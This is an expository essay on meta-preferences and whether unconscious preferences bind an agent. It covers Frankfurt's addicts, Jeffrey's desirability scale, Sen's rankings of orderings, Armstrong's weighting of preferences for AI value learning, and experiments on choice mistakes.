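# Meta-preferences, and whether an agent can be bound by preferences it does not consciously hold

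## Preferences about preferences, and what it would mean to be bound by one

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option or state of affairs above another, such as tea above coffee. Most preferences are first-order, meaning that they concern something other than the person's own preferences. But a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he did not want it. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. Philosophers also call this a second-order or higher-order preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt did much to popularize the idea when he argued in 1971 that the ability to form desires about one's own desires is what makes someone a person.

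People also overlook some of what they prefer. A man may talk for years about retiring before he realizes what his family already knows, that he would hate it. Moral philosophers, philosophers of action and decision theorists all have an interest in whether a preference like his can bind him. The question is hard to state because "not consciously held" covers at least three situations and "bound" covers at least five relations.

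### Preferences and their orders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It belongs to an agent, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, and it compares two things, whereas a desire can have a single object. Preferences and desires are still closely related. Someone who strongly desires her father's health and weakly desires clean laundry prefers the former, other things being equal. Much of the literature on second-order attitudes is about desires, but most of its claims also apply to preferences.

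Decision theorists write strict preference as A ≻ B and treat some of its logical properties as part of its meaning. One is asymmetry: if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A. Let S stand for smoking and N for not smoking. The smoker's first-order preference is S ≻ N. His meta-preference ranks two states of his own mind, placing the state of preferring N to S above the state of preferring S to N. Because the two preferences have different objects, he can hold both without violating asymmetry, though whether he can do so and be fully rational is a separate question.

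A conflict between two first-order preferences can look like a conflict between a first-order preference and a meta-preference. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a smoker who is trying to quit. For a month, he craves cigarettes almost constantly but also wants not to have one, because he knows that they cause cancer. Both desires are about smoking, so both are first-order. He has a meta-preference only if he also wants to be rid of the craving, or wants it not to move him to smoke.

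Wanting to be rid of a desire is different from wanting not to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives an example of the latter, a sleeper who wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside and also wants not to act on that desire. He may not mind the anger. He may simply not want rocks thrown at his window, in which case his second-order desire is instrumental and would vanish if the reveller were harmless. Or he may want to be civil and tolerant, and keeping quiet would be an instance of that rather than a means to it. So a meta-preference need not express anything deep about the person who has it, though some do.

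All of this treats preferences as states of mind. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) defends this mentalist view, on which a woman's preference for David Bowie over the Backstreet Boys is a state of her neural system that causes her to put on Bowie when she has the choice. Many economists have favoured a behaviourist reading, on which strictly preferring one option to another just means never choosing the other when both are available. On that reading, a person's choices determine what she prefers, and her sincere denials count for little. But people also have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as the outcomes of a lottery. Meta-preferences are often like this, since the smoker, for example, doesn't get to choose which cravings to have. The mentalist reading is therefore more useful here, although it makes preferences harder to observe.

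### Three ways of not holding a preference consciously

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) points out that a person can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at any moment, and the same is true of preferences. A *tacit* preference is one that the agent does not now have in mind but would readily recognise if asked. For example, few people have ever considered whether their father's health matters more to them than their laundry, but almost all would immediately say that it does.

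People must have a great many tacit preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the philosopher John Pollock calculated that a mind would need at least a billion billion separate pairwise preferences to encode what it could generate from about three hundred basic desires. If he is right, a person works out most of her preferences when the occasion arises, so she can "readily recognise" a preference without retrieving it from memory.

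In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two bets with nearly the same expected value, about four dollars, and then bid for each. Many chose one bet but bid more for the other. When options are this close in value, the way people are asked may create the preference instead of revealing it. A ready answer is therefore not always proof of an earlier preference, though this doesn't undermine the example of the father and the laundry.

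An *unconscious* preference influences an agent who does not recognise it when asked and may sincerely deny having it. The entry on desire gives the example of someone whose desire for a new inkstand makes him move clumsily and smash the old one, though the desire never affects his thoughts or feelings. Both unconscious and tacit preferences can guide behaviour, but they differ in how the agent responds when asked about them.

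Some philosophers deny that a desire can be active without being part of conscious life. They tend to identify desires with pleasures, or with ways in which things seem good. On their view, the clumsy man has at most a disposition to form a desire. Others would say it is indeterminate whether he has the desire. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely affirm a claim whenever they think about it but react and decide as if it were false. It proposes that such people neither quite have the belief nor quite lack it. Something similar may be true of many preferences that people disown.

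An *idealised* preference is one the agent does not have but would have after some improvement, such as fuller information, a calmer mood or longer and better reasoning. Suppose a woman has never heard of fluoride and buys toothpaste by its flavour. If she learned that fluoride prevents cavities, she would prefer the tube that contains it. She does not yet have this preference, even unconsciously, so it cannot explain what she buys, make her feel uneasy at the till or cause a slip of the tongue. She could, however, have a *belief* about what she would prefer if she knew more, and that belief might well influence her.

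In the tacit case, a person's ranking has a gap that only one answer would fill, and she can find that answer by introspection or simple inference. In other cases, several answers would fill the gap equally well, and it is undetermined how she will end up ranking the options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of preferences that are incomplete in this way. Calling the result of her later reflection "what she preferred all along" is accurate only in the tacit case. How philosophers specify the improvements, and whether these yield a definite result, is a large separate subject.

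All three descriptions apply to both first-order and second-order preferences. Someone who has never asked himself whether he minds being competitive may still have a tacit preference about his own preferences. The smoker might form the wish to be rid of his craving only if he had a frank talk with a doctor.

### Five things that "bound" can mean

To say that a preference binds an agent may be to say any of the following:

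1. It gives the agent a reason to act.
2. Consistency requires the agent either to act on it or to give it up.
3. The agent is responsible for what flows from it.
4. It fixes what is good for the agent.
5. Other people may hold the agent to it.

These relations often occur together, which is why people run them together, but each can hold where another fails.

A person can have a reason to choose what is worse for himself, if that is what he prefers. Heathwood begins with a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. The man does what he most prefers, but it is plainly not what is best for him. A defender of the view that getting what one wants is what makes life go well can reply that death deprives the man of all the satisfactions he would have had later. Heathwood therefore adds a case in which nobody dies. Two friends both long for the last slice of pizza. One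 pretends to be full and craves the slice all evening, but continues to prefer that his friend had it. He had a reason to give it up, even though he would have been better off eating it.

The earlier example of the smoker illustrates the same point. Suppose he resists for the whole miserable month and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Resisting did him no good, but given what he knew, he had every reason to do it.

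A person can be responsible for acting on a disposition that gives him no reason to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want music or news. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave the man even a slight reason to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds that satisfying it would not benefit him. But if the man knows about his habit and walks through a hospital ward at night when he could easily have gone around it, the patients woken by the radios he turns on may fairly blame him.

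Quinn aimed the example at the Humean view that an agent's reasons depend on her desires. Humeans can reply that the state is too minimal to count as the relevant kind of desire. Heathwood makes a similar distinction about well-being. He separates wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, as a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only attraction bears on how well a life goes.

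Consistency binds an agent less than it seems to. Consider a collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. To be consistent, she must give up at least one of these preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which, and it gives her no reason to want any particular stamp. Some philosophers extend the demand for consistency across orders, so that a first-order preference is open to criticism when it fails to comply with a second-order one. This extension is contentious, because the smoker could remove the conflict just as well by ceasing to mind that he smokes.

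What other people may demand of a person also differs from what she has reason to do and what would do her good. Suppose a nurse tells her colleagues that she prefers nights, and they arrange their childcare around her. If she comes to hate nights a month later, her colleagues may still have a claim on her for a while, though the preference is gone and satisfying it would do her no good. A man who privately longs to learn the piano has a reason to take lessons, but nobody is entitled to complain if he never does. The matter is more delicate when other people say what a person's idealised preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of paternalism when others decide which of a person's preferences count towards her welfare, and they take an even greater liberty if they hold her to a preference she has never had.

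The word "commitment" fits more than one item on the list. An agent who acts against a commitment is answerable for it, but she may be answerable to her own standards, which is close to consistency, or to other people.

### The case of Ines

Ines, an invented example, works in her family's firm and sincerely says that she wants to leave. She is expressing the desire directly, which philosophers call *avowing* it, rather than reporting evidence about herself as she might report her blood pressure. She adds that she has no wish to feel otherwise. Yet she renews her contract every year, and she is ashamed when the firm neglects its old customers. If she thought about it long and honestly, she might endorse her loyalty to the firm.

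The facts about Ines point to several kinds of preference. Her preference for leaving is conscious and first-order. Her remark that she has no wish to feel otherwise concerns her own attitudes, so it bears on her meta-preferences. The renewals and the shame suggest an unconscious preference for staying, or at least a separate preference for seeing the customers well treated. The endorsement she would perhaps give is idealised, and it cannot be what makes her sign because it does not yet exist.

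What counts as evidence of her desires also depends on the theory of desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Her yearly signature is then considerable evidence of what she desires, unless she signs for the salary or because she dreads a family quarrel. If desire is a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, her shame is better evidence. If to desire something is to believe it good, her own testimony regains much of its value as evidence.

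But suppose the loyalty is real. Does it give her a reason to stay, even though she sees none? Does consistency require her either to act on it wholeheartedly or to give it up, and how could she do either without knowing she has it? If the firm puts off finding a successor because she always signs, is she responsible for the delay, or can she answer that she always said she wanted to leave? Would staying be good for her, or is signing more like the radio example, something she does every year without being drawn to it? And may her family, who have watched her blush over a forgotten customer, tell her that she belongs there and hold her to it?

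## How preferences of different orders are ranked and combined

The smoker can prefer smoking and wish he didn't prefer it without contradicting himself. But this doesn't settle how the two preferences bear on each other, or what he should do when offered a cigarette. In "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way to put both preferences on one scale.

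### Jeffrey's single scale

Decision theorists disagree about what kind of thing people rank. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage held that people rank acts, which he treated as functions that assign a consequence to each state of nature. This separates the agent from nature. Jeffrey, in *Frameworks for preference* (1974), explains that he and Ethan Bolker instead ranked propositions and counted the agent as part of nature. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is then a proposition, just like "I smoke tonight" or "it rains tonight", so a theory that ranks propositions can rank it without any additions.

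Jeffrey's notation makes this easy to see. According to Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, "Pref" works as a connective that joins two sentences into a longer one, much as a symbol for "implies" does. Let S stand for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains". Since "S Pref A" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "Pref":

- S Pref A
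- (A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

The second line is consistent with the first because an agent can rank A Pref S highly without having that preference, just as a man can rank being rich above being poor without being rich.

A numerical example shows that the two lines are consistent. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it might come true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Suppose the smoker thinks about tonight as follows. The figures are invented, and for simplicity he assigns zero probability to smoking while preferring to abstain.

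| What might be true of him tonight | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.6 | 6 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.3 | 3 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.1 | 7 |

Smoking has a desirability of 6, because it can come true in only one way. Abstaining can come true in two ways, so its desirability is their probability-weighted average, (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 7) ÷ 0.4 = 4. Preferring to smoke has a desirability of (0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3) ÷ 0.9 = 5, and preferring to abstain has a desirability of 7. From highest to lowest, the ranking is preferring to abstain (7), smoking (6), preferring to smoke (5) and abstaining (4). The agent therefore prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather prefer abstaining, and both preferences fit on one consistent scale.

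The result depends on what he thinks abstaining would indicate. If he assigned a probability of 0.35 to abstaining and being content with it, and only 0.05 to abstaining in misery, the desirability of abstaining would rise to 6.5 and he would no longer prefer to smoke. This is because desirability in Jeffrey's sense measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and learning that he had abstained would now be good news about his cravings.

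Another argument is that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has, in which case Jeffrey's model could not describe a rational but unwilling addict. A simplified example shows why someone might think so. Smoking is worth 6 and abstaining 4, whichever the smoker prefers. If he smokes two nights in three when he prefers smoking, and never when he prefers abstaining, then preferring to smoke is worth about 5.3 and preferring to abstain is worth 4. He should therefore be glad that he prefers smoking, since this makes him more likely to do what he ranks higher.

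The smoker in the table avoids this because he cares about more than whether he smokes. He values abstaining contentedly at 7 and abstaining with a craving at only 3. Some unwilling addicts may not be like him. Heathwood's smoker objects only to the cancer, so his complaint belongs in his first-order ranking.

Someone may also care about what her choice expresses. A person who gives a friend the last slice of pizza may value the act of giving as well as the friend's enjoyment, and would be disappointed if the slice had fallen on the friend's plate by accident. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) proposes axioms for such an agent, who prefers "preferring x to y" if she values willingly giving up y for x more than giving up x for y. Ji's representation contains an ideal preference over outcomes and a rule that assigns each menu a reference option,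 against which the agent assesses her act of choosing.

### Sen's rankings of whole orderings

Jeffrey's smoker ranks one preference against its reverse. In papers of 1974 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen ranked whole orderings of outcomes, and he used the prisoner's dilemma to show why someone might want to do this. In the dilemma, two people must each choose whether to co-operate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs used here are from MacIntosh's *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the first number in each cell is yours.

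| | The other co-operates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You co-operate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If you care only about your own payoff, you do better by defecting whatever the other person does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. The other person reasons the same way, so you each get 2 when you could have had 3.

Sen compared this selfish ordering with two others. In the table below, CD means that you co-operate and the other person defects, and the remaining pairs work the same way.

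| Ordering | Best to worst | If the other co-operates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | DC, CC, DD, CD | You defect | You defect |
| Assurance | CC, DC, DD, CD | You co-operate | You defect |
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | You co-operate | You co-operate |

The selfish and assurance orderings differ only in their top two places, but two people with assurance orderings will both co-operate if each trusts the other to do so. Two people with other-regarding orderings will co-operate even without that trust. In both cases they end up with 3 each, which is better for both of them than what two selfish people would get, even judged by the selfish ordering.

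Sen suggested that a morality could rank the preference orderings themselves, with the other-regarding one first, assurance second and the selfish one last. This ranking gives more guidance than only telling people to have the best ordering. A woman who cannot bring herself to co-operate with people who cheat her can still see that assurance is better than selfishness. She does not have to change how she feels, because Sen allowed that people might act *as if* they had a different ordering.

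However, her selfish ordering alone gives her no reason to change. Acting on the other-regarding ordering gives her 1 instead of 2 if the other person defects, and 3 instead of 4 if the other person co-operates. She gains only if the other person changes too. So she needs either some reason to expect that or a moral view about how the two of them should fare, and the meta-ranking expresses such a view without proving it.

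In the 1977 paper, Sen distinguished several orderings that one person might have. One reflects her welfare, another her interests apart from any sympathy for other people, and a third the choices she makes. The most moral ordering might be any of these or a different one. Sen did not say how much authority the ranking of orderings has over what she should do.

### Whether the higher order should win

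One view is that a higher-order preference overrides a lower-order one because it is an evaluation of the lower-order preference, but not vice versa. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised the possibility of a decision theory built on this principle, although he also argued that a higher-order desire is not a decisive judgement about what to do.

Some meta-preferences are weak or silly, which is a problem for the trumping principle. A. C. W. Bethel imagined someone who wants a Porsche and also wants not to want such things. He may reflect and conclude that he ought to get rid of the second desire because it is spoiling his fun. Under the trumping principle, he should still follow that desire, even though he thinks he would be better off without it. A faint wish to be an opera lover would also outweigh a strong aversion to sitting through four hours of opera tonight. Gary Watson objected more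 generally that higher-order desires are only more desires, with no special standing among the others.

In 2011, Donald Bruckner assumed that a preference for one thing over another gives a person some reason to pursue it, and asked what second-order preferences add. He rejected the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones, and also the milder view that a first-order preference gains extra force when the agent prefers to have it. In his view, second-order preferences matter only to actions that would change or maintain the agent's first-order preferences, not to actions aimed at ordinary ends, and they belong in a single ordering with everything else she prefers.

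If a friend offers the smoker a cigarette while he craves one, smoking it is worth 6 to him and refusing it is worth 3, even though he wishes he had a different preference. But if a doctor offers him a harmless pill that would make him prefer to abstain, taking it would move him from a state worth 5 to one worth 7, so he has good reason to take it. He could reasonably smoke while waiting for the pill to work.

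Most smokers have no such pill and have to lose their craving by refusing cigarettes. Suppose that refusing one tonight leaves a smoker 3 units worse off but raises by 10 percentage points the chance that he will prefer abstaining on each of the next twenty evenings. If each evening on which he prefers abstaining is worth 2 more units to him, he can expect to gain 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4, so he should refuse. If the effect lasted only ten evenings, he could expect to gain only 2, so he should smoke. This is consistent with Bruckner's position, because the refusal now counts as an action that changes a preference. But where habits are involved, very few actions will be aimed *only* at ordinary ends.

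Bruckner distinguished a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective evaluation of a first-order one. He discussed Kara, who would prefer to have a preference for spending now over saving now. Someone might object that this cannot be what Kara wants all things considered. Bruckner agreed that her second-order preference has little normative force, but attributed this to its being only a preference, not a considered judgement. If that is right, some of the intuitive authority of higher-order preferences comes from the care with which people often form them, and a carelessly formed one should have little of that authority.

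### Armstrong's weights

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, describes three quite different ways a smoker's meta-preference can show itself. The smoker might take a pill that would stop him smoking, or he might feel and talk like someone who wants to quit. Or, if people were training a powerful AI to serve him, he might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among his real preferences. Bruckner's account fits the pill example. Trying to change the code expresses a wish about how much a preference should count, which is the role Stuart Armstrong gives to meta-preferences.

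In 2019, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tried to describe how one person's preferences at one time might be combined into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. He wanted something that an AI could act on. His procedure starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that a person makes in her mental models, usually between two situations that differ in one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)." He uses mental models because behaviour alone does not determine what a person prefers, and he fills the gaps with brief hypothetical questions. He admits that counting these comparisons as her preferences is an assumption that no fact about nature requires.

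Each partial preference has a weight that reflects its intensity. The procedure groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered, so that a fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. It then puts the weights on a common scale and adds up the preferences. Armstrong thinks most conflicts will allow a compromise. For example, a man with both charitable and murderous impulses might do charity work and play violent video games.

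He treats some preferences about the kind of person one is differently, because they seem more fragile. For these he suggests a "smooth minimum", which stays close to the lowest score, instead of adding the scores. If honesty falls from 5 to 0 while loyalty rises from 5 to 10, their sum stays the same, but the minimum falls from 5 to 0. Great success in being loyal would therefore not make up for a complete failure to be honest.

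In Armstrong's proposal, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Bruckner rejects this as an account of instrumental rationality because it lets endorsement add to a preference's force. There may also be double counting if the person's distaste for a craving has already lowered the value of indulging it. But Armstrong is deciding how someone else should represent the person, and the person's opinion of her own fears seems relevant to that. He does not let higher-order preferences win automatically. For example, a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

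Suppose a woman called Nadia has a fear of flying with a weight of 0.6 and a preference for visiting her sister overseas with a weight of 0.5. With nothing else to consider, she stays at home. But suppose she also has a meta-preference against being ruled by fear, which cuts the weight of the fear by 30 per cent. The new weight is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, which is less than 0.5, so she flies.

Armstrong does not prescribe this multiplication, which is only one illustration of how a meta-preference might lower a weight. Other rules can give other answers for a meta-preference of strength 0.3:

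| Rule | Weight of the fear afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the fear by 30 per cent | 0.42 | She flies |
| Subtract 0.3 from the fear | 0.30 | She flies |
| Ignore a meta-preference that is weaker than its target | 0.60 | She stays |
| Let the higher order always win | 0 | She flies |

Even the first two rules disagree if the fear is stronger. At 0.75, the percentage cut leaves 0.525 and she stays, while subtraction leaves 0.45 and she flies. The result also depends on how the procedure divides her fear. Suppose that half of the original 0.6 is fear of a crash and half is dread of being shut in, and that she objects only to the fear of a crash. The percentage cut leaves 0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51, and she stays. Her psychology can be the same in these calculations, with only the description of it changing.

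Nadia may also think that she is too hard on herself. If this third-order preference halves the effect of the second-order one, the cut is only 15 per cent and the fear keeps a weight of 0.51, so she again stays. The procedure must settle the third-order preference first and work downwards to get this result. Armstrong therefore requires an ordering in which each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it.

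Self-reference can break the ordering. Suppose a man wants to discount by 30 per cent every preference he got from a self-help book, and he got *this* preference from a self-help book. It should then discount itself, so its final strength c satisfies c = 0.3 × (1 − c), which gives about 0.23. Under the multiplication rule, then, a modest meta-preference reaches a stable strength. If he instead wants to disregard such preferences completely, that preference cancels itself when it counts in full, but once it is cancelled, nothing stops it from counting in full again, so applying the rule repeatedly moves its strength between 1 and 0 without end.

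Armstrong notes that a preference for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it could reinforce itself, but a preference for complex values is also simple, so it could undermine itself. He thinks logicians' tools can probably handle explicit paradoxes. He is more worried by people's common habit of rejecting values because someone else imposed them. If an AI told a person "this is what you really prefer", she would very likely answer "no", and Armstrong has no settled account of what should happen then.

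### Subconscious and conditional preferences

The procedure does not require a person to be aware of her preferences. Armstrong suggests treating some automatic reactions as subconscious partial preferences. This poses little difficulty when the person endorses the reaction, as people do with their instinctive fear of touching fire. It is harder when she would like to lose the reaction, such as a fear of flying, and harder still when she endorses it only in part. For example, most people would not want to be crippled by fear on a fairground ride, but they would not want the ride to feel perfectly safe and bland either.

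If Ines has a mental model in which staying at the family firm is better than leaving, the procedure counts that preference whether or not she would acknowledge it. Her remark that she has no wish to feel otherwise might raise the weight of her preference for leaving. Her preference for staying would still count, and a meta-preference she is also unaware of might restore some of its weight.

Many meta-preferences are conditional. Someone may want to adopt a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a political cause if it leads to disasters. Some people want to keep a belief even against strong evidence, unless most of their friends give it up. Armstrong notes that whether to call a preference conditional is often a matter of taste. "I love chocolate" and "I would love chocolate if it were delicious" mean nearly the same thing for someone who already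 finds it delicious.

The condition matters more when other people can bring it about. If a woman wants to believe whatever a long and persuasive theory tells her, a skilful talker can give her almost any preference and then claim that she authorised it. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate her could fulfil the condition. He would also give more weight to a conditional preference that fits a consistent story about who she is or wants to be. This protects her from manipulation, but it also excludes some conversions by long, good arguments that she might have welcomed.

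One critic of the procedure objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them may disagree. Armstrong acknowledges this element of choice. He describes the result as constructed, with no "actual preferences" to check it against, and hopes that different reasonable ways of constructing it will all avoid disaster.

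### What people do when a rule and a choice conflict

Savage once found that his own choices between gambles violated one of his axioms. He changed his mind about the gambles and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They used six axioms about choices between lotteries:

- *Transitivity:* someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C.
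- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* someone who chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A from A and B.
- *Dominance:* someone chooses the lottery that gives the better chance of beating any given prize.
- *Independence:* mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not reverse a choice between them.
- *Branch independence:* replacing a part that two lotteries share does not reverse a choice between them.
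- *Consistency:* someone who chooses A over B once always does.

The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first saw each axiom as a general rule, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the relevant choice themselves. The decision could affect their pay. For example, someone who selected transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C might automatically receive A instead of choosing between A and C. The researchers also showed participants a "control" version of each axiom, with the conclusion reversed, to test whether they would accept any rule they were shown.

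Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many of which the researchers had picked from earlier studies because people tend to violate the axioms on them. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had selected and her choices. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85 per cent of participants selected any given axiom, against about 11 per cent for the controls. But wanting to follow an axiom did not help them to follow it. Those who had selected an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not selected it did so 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When the participants saw their 468 violations of axioms they had selected, they responded as follows:

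| Response | Axioms | Control rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still conflicted | 3% | 11% |

Selecting an axiom expresses a preference about the pattern of one's own choices, so it is a kind of meta-preference, though a rather abstract one. When participants resolved a clash between an axiom and their particular choices, they favored the axiom nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But participants changed their choices in fewer than half of all clashes, and they would have done so almost every time if they treated higher-order preferences as overriding.

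Participants may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31 per cent unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40 per cent at the last, although that difference might also be due to chance. In a version where it cost a dollar to decline a rule, the rise was much clearer, from 33 to 65 per cent. But people may also have had a principled reason to leave a conflict unresolved, since someone can want to follow a rule in general and still make an exception, as people do with diets.

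The pooled figures also hide large differences between the axioms. Participants changed their choices in 78 per cent of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29 per cent of conflicts with dominance, the axiom they had selected most often. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to account for repeated observations of the same people and axioms. Participants' revisions reliably favoured the axiom over the control for only two of the six axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

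People may still care about the other four. Participants changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with consistency, but only seven conflicts occurred with its control, too few for a useful comparison. Dominance, independence and branch independence are also harder to grasp, so participants may not have understood what they had done wrong. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives alone, and replicated the original results with smaller effects.

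Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence axiom in an online study of 500 people. Participants who had violated the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, and the rate was the same for the control, a reversed version of the axiom. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom (36 versus 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This does not fit the expectation that more reflective people will side with the higher-order preference, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

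*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of letting people select the rules first with Humphrey and Kruse's approach of presenting participants with arguments for them. Humphrey and Kruse found that participants still violated the independence axiom after reading Savage's arguments for it. Some may have misunderstood the arguments, but others may have understood them and kept their choices on purpose. Those who did so would have no meta-preference for this kind of consistency, and Savage's word "error" would not apply to them.

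## Whether endorsement makes a desire the agent's own

When Savage "corrected" his choices between gambles, he sided with his axiom against the choices he had made. Philosophers call this *endorsement* or *identification*. Many think that endorsing a desire not only adds weight to it but also makes it the agent's own, and that a desire she rejects becomes more like something that happens to her. Someone who has never noticed a preference has had no obvious occasion to endorse it. Whether it can still be hers depends on what endorsement involves, and Frankfurt, who started the modern debate, changed his mind about that more than once.

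### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, defines a person's will as the desire that moves him all the way to action, or would do so if he acted. A person's will differs from his intention, since he may firmly intend to stay sober and still drink.

People can want to have a desire without wanting it to move them to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to feel some desire for the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't get any. Another man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called a wish like this man's a *second-order volition* and held that having such volitions is essential to being a person. A creature that has desires but no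 second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults may be wanton some of the time. A wanton can still reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts who all have the same irresistible addiction.

| Addict | What he wants | Which desire he wants to win | Does he have the will he wants? |
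|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and also to refrain | The desire to refrain | No |
| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | He has no preference | The question does not arise |
| Willing | To take the drug | The desire to take it | Yes, though he could not have had another |

The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and both desires are literally his. But according to Frankfurt, he makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" by siding with it, and he withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The wanton may have the same conflicting desires and be just as frustrated, but he cannot lose the struggle because he does not care which desire prevails.

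The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, but his will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he wanted his will to be different. Frankfurt still held that he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, since his craving prevails partly because he wants it to. The philosopher Scanlon separates the question of whether the addict is responsible for what he does from the question of whether he suffers from an inner unfreedom that is bad from his own point of view. The unwilling addict is unfree and not responsible, whereas the willing addict is responsible even though he lacks free will.

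The willing addict may still have no good reason to take the drug. Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

### Whether a volition can be unconscious

On Frankfurt's account, a second-order volition can be unconscious. He wrote that the desires he was discussing "may be conscious or unconscious". On his usage, a man can want something while feeling nothing at the prospect of it, and even while believing that he does not want it. A footnote extends these remarks to the desire to have a certain first-order desire. Later in the essay, Frankfurt added that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about their first-order ones.

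Volitions are a kind of second-order desire, so the footnote should cover them too. But Frankfurt also connected second-order desires with "reflective self-evaluation", and thought that only a rational creature, capable of becoming critically aware of its own will, could form a volition. The most natural way to reconcile these remarks is that a person needs the *capacity* to reflect but need not use it every time. Frankfurt said that some people act kindly when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. A woman might for years want her generosity to prevail over her stinginess without ever thinking of it in those terms.

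This makes it hard to tell some persons from wantons. A man who says he does not care whether ambition drives him may be right, or he may have a volition that he hides from himself. Frankfurt gave no test for telling which, but his description of the willing addict suggests one, because that addict would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. If the supposedly indifferent man rereads his rivals' reviews whenever his ambition flags, he may well want to be ambitious. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) remarked that people put considerable effort into finding out what they are really like and what they are up to, which suggests that they do not always know which of their desires they have sided with.

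### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, begins his objection that higher-order desires are only more desires by asking whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to prevail, but he might not care whether that second-order wish is fulfilled. If he needs a third-order volition to make the second-order one his own, he will need a fourth-order volition to make the third-order one his own, and so on without end. Wherever the series stops, he may be indifferent to the desire at the top.

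The other part is about authority, and it would remain even if nobody could form desires above the second order. If an addict's wish to refrain already conflicts with his craving, a wish about that conflict seems to be one more competing desire, and being about the other two doesn't give it authority over them. An addict might also have two conflicting second-order desires, one to be sober and one to stop being so hard on himself, and their order would not help him choose between them.

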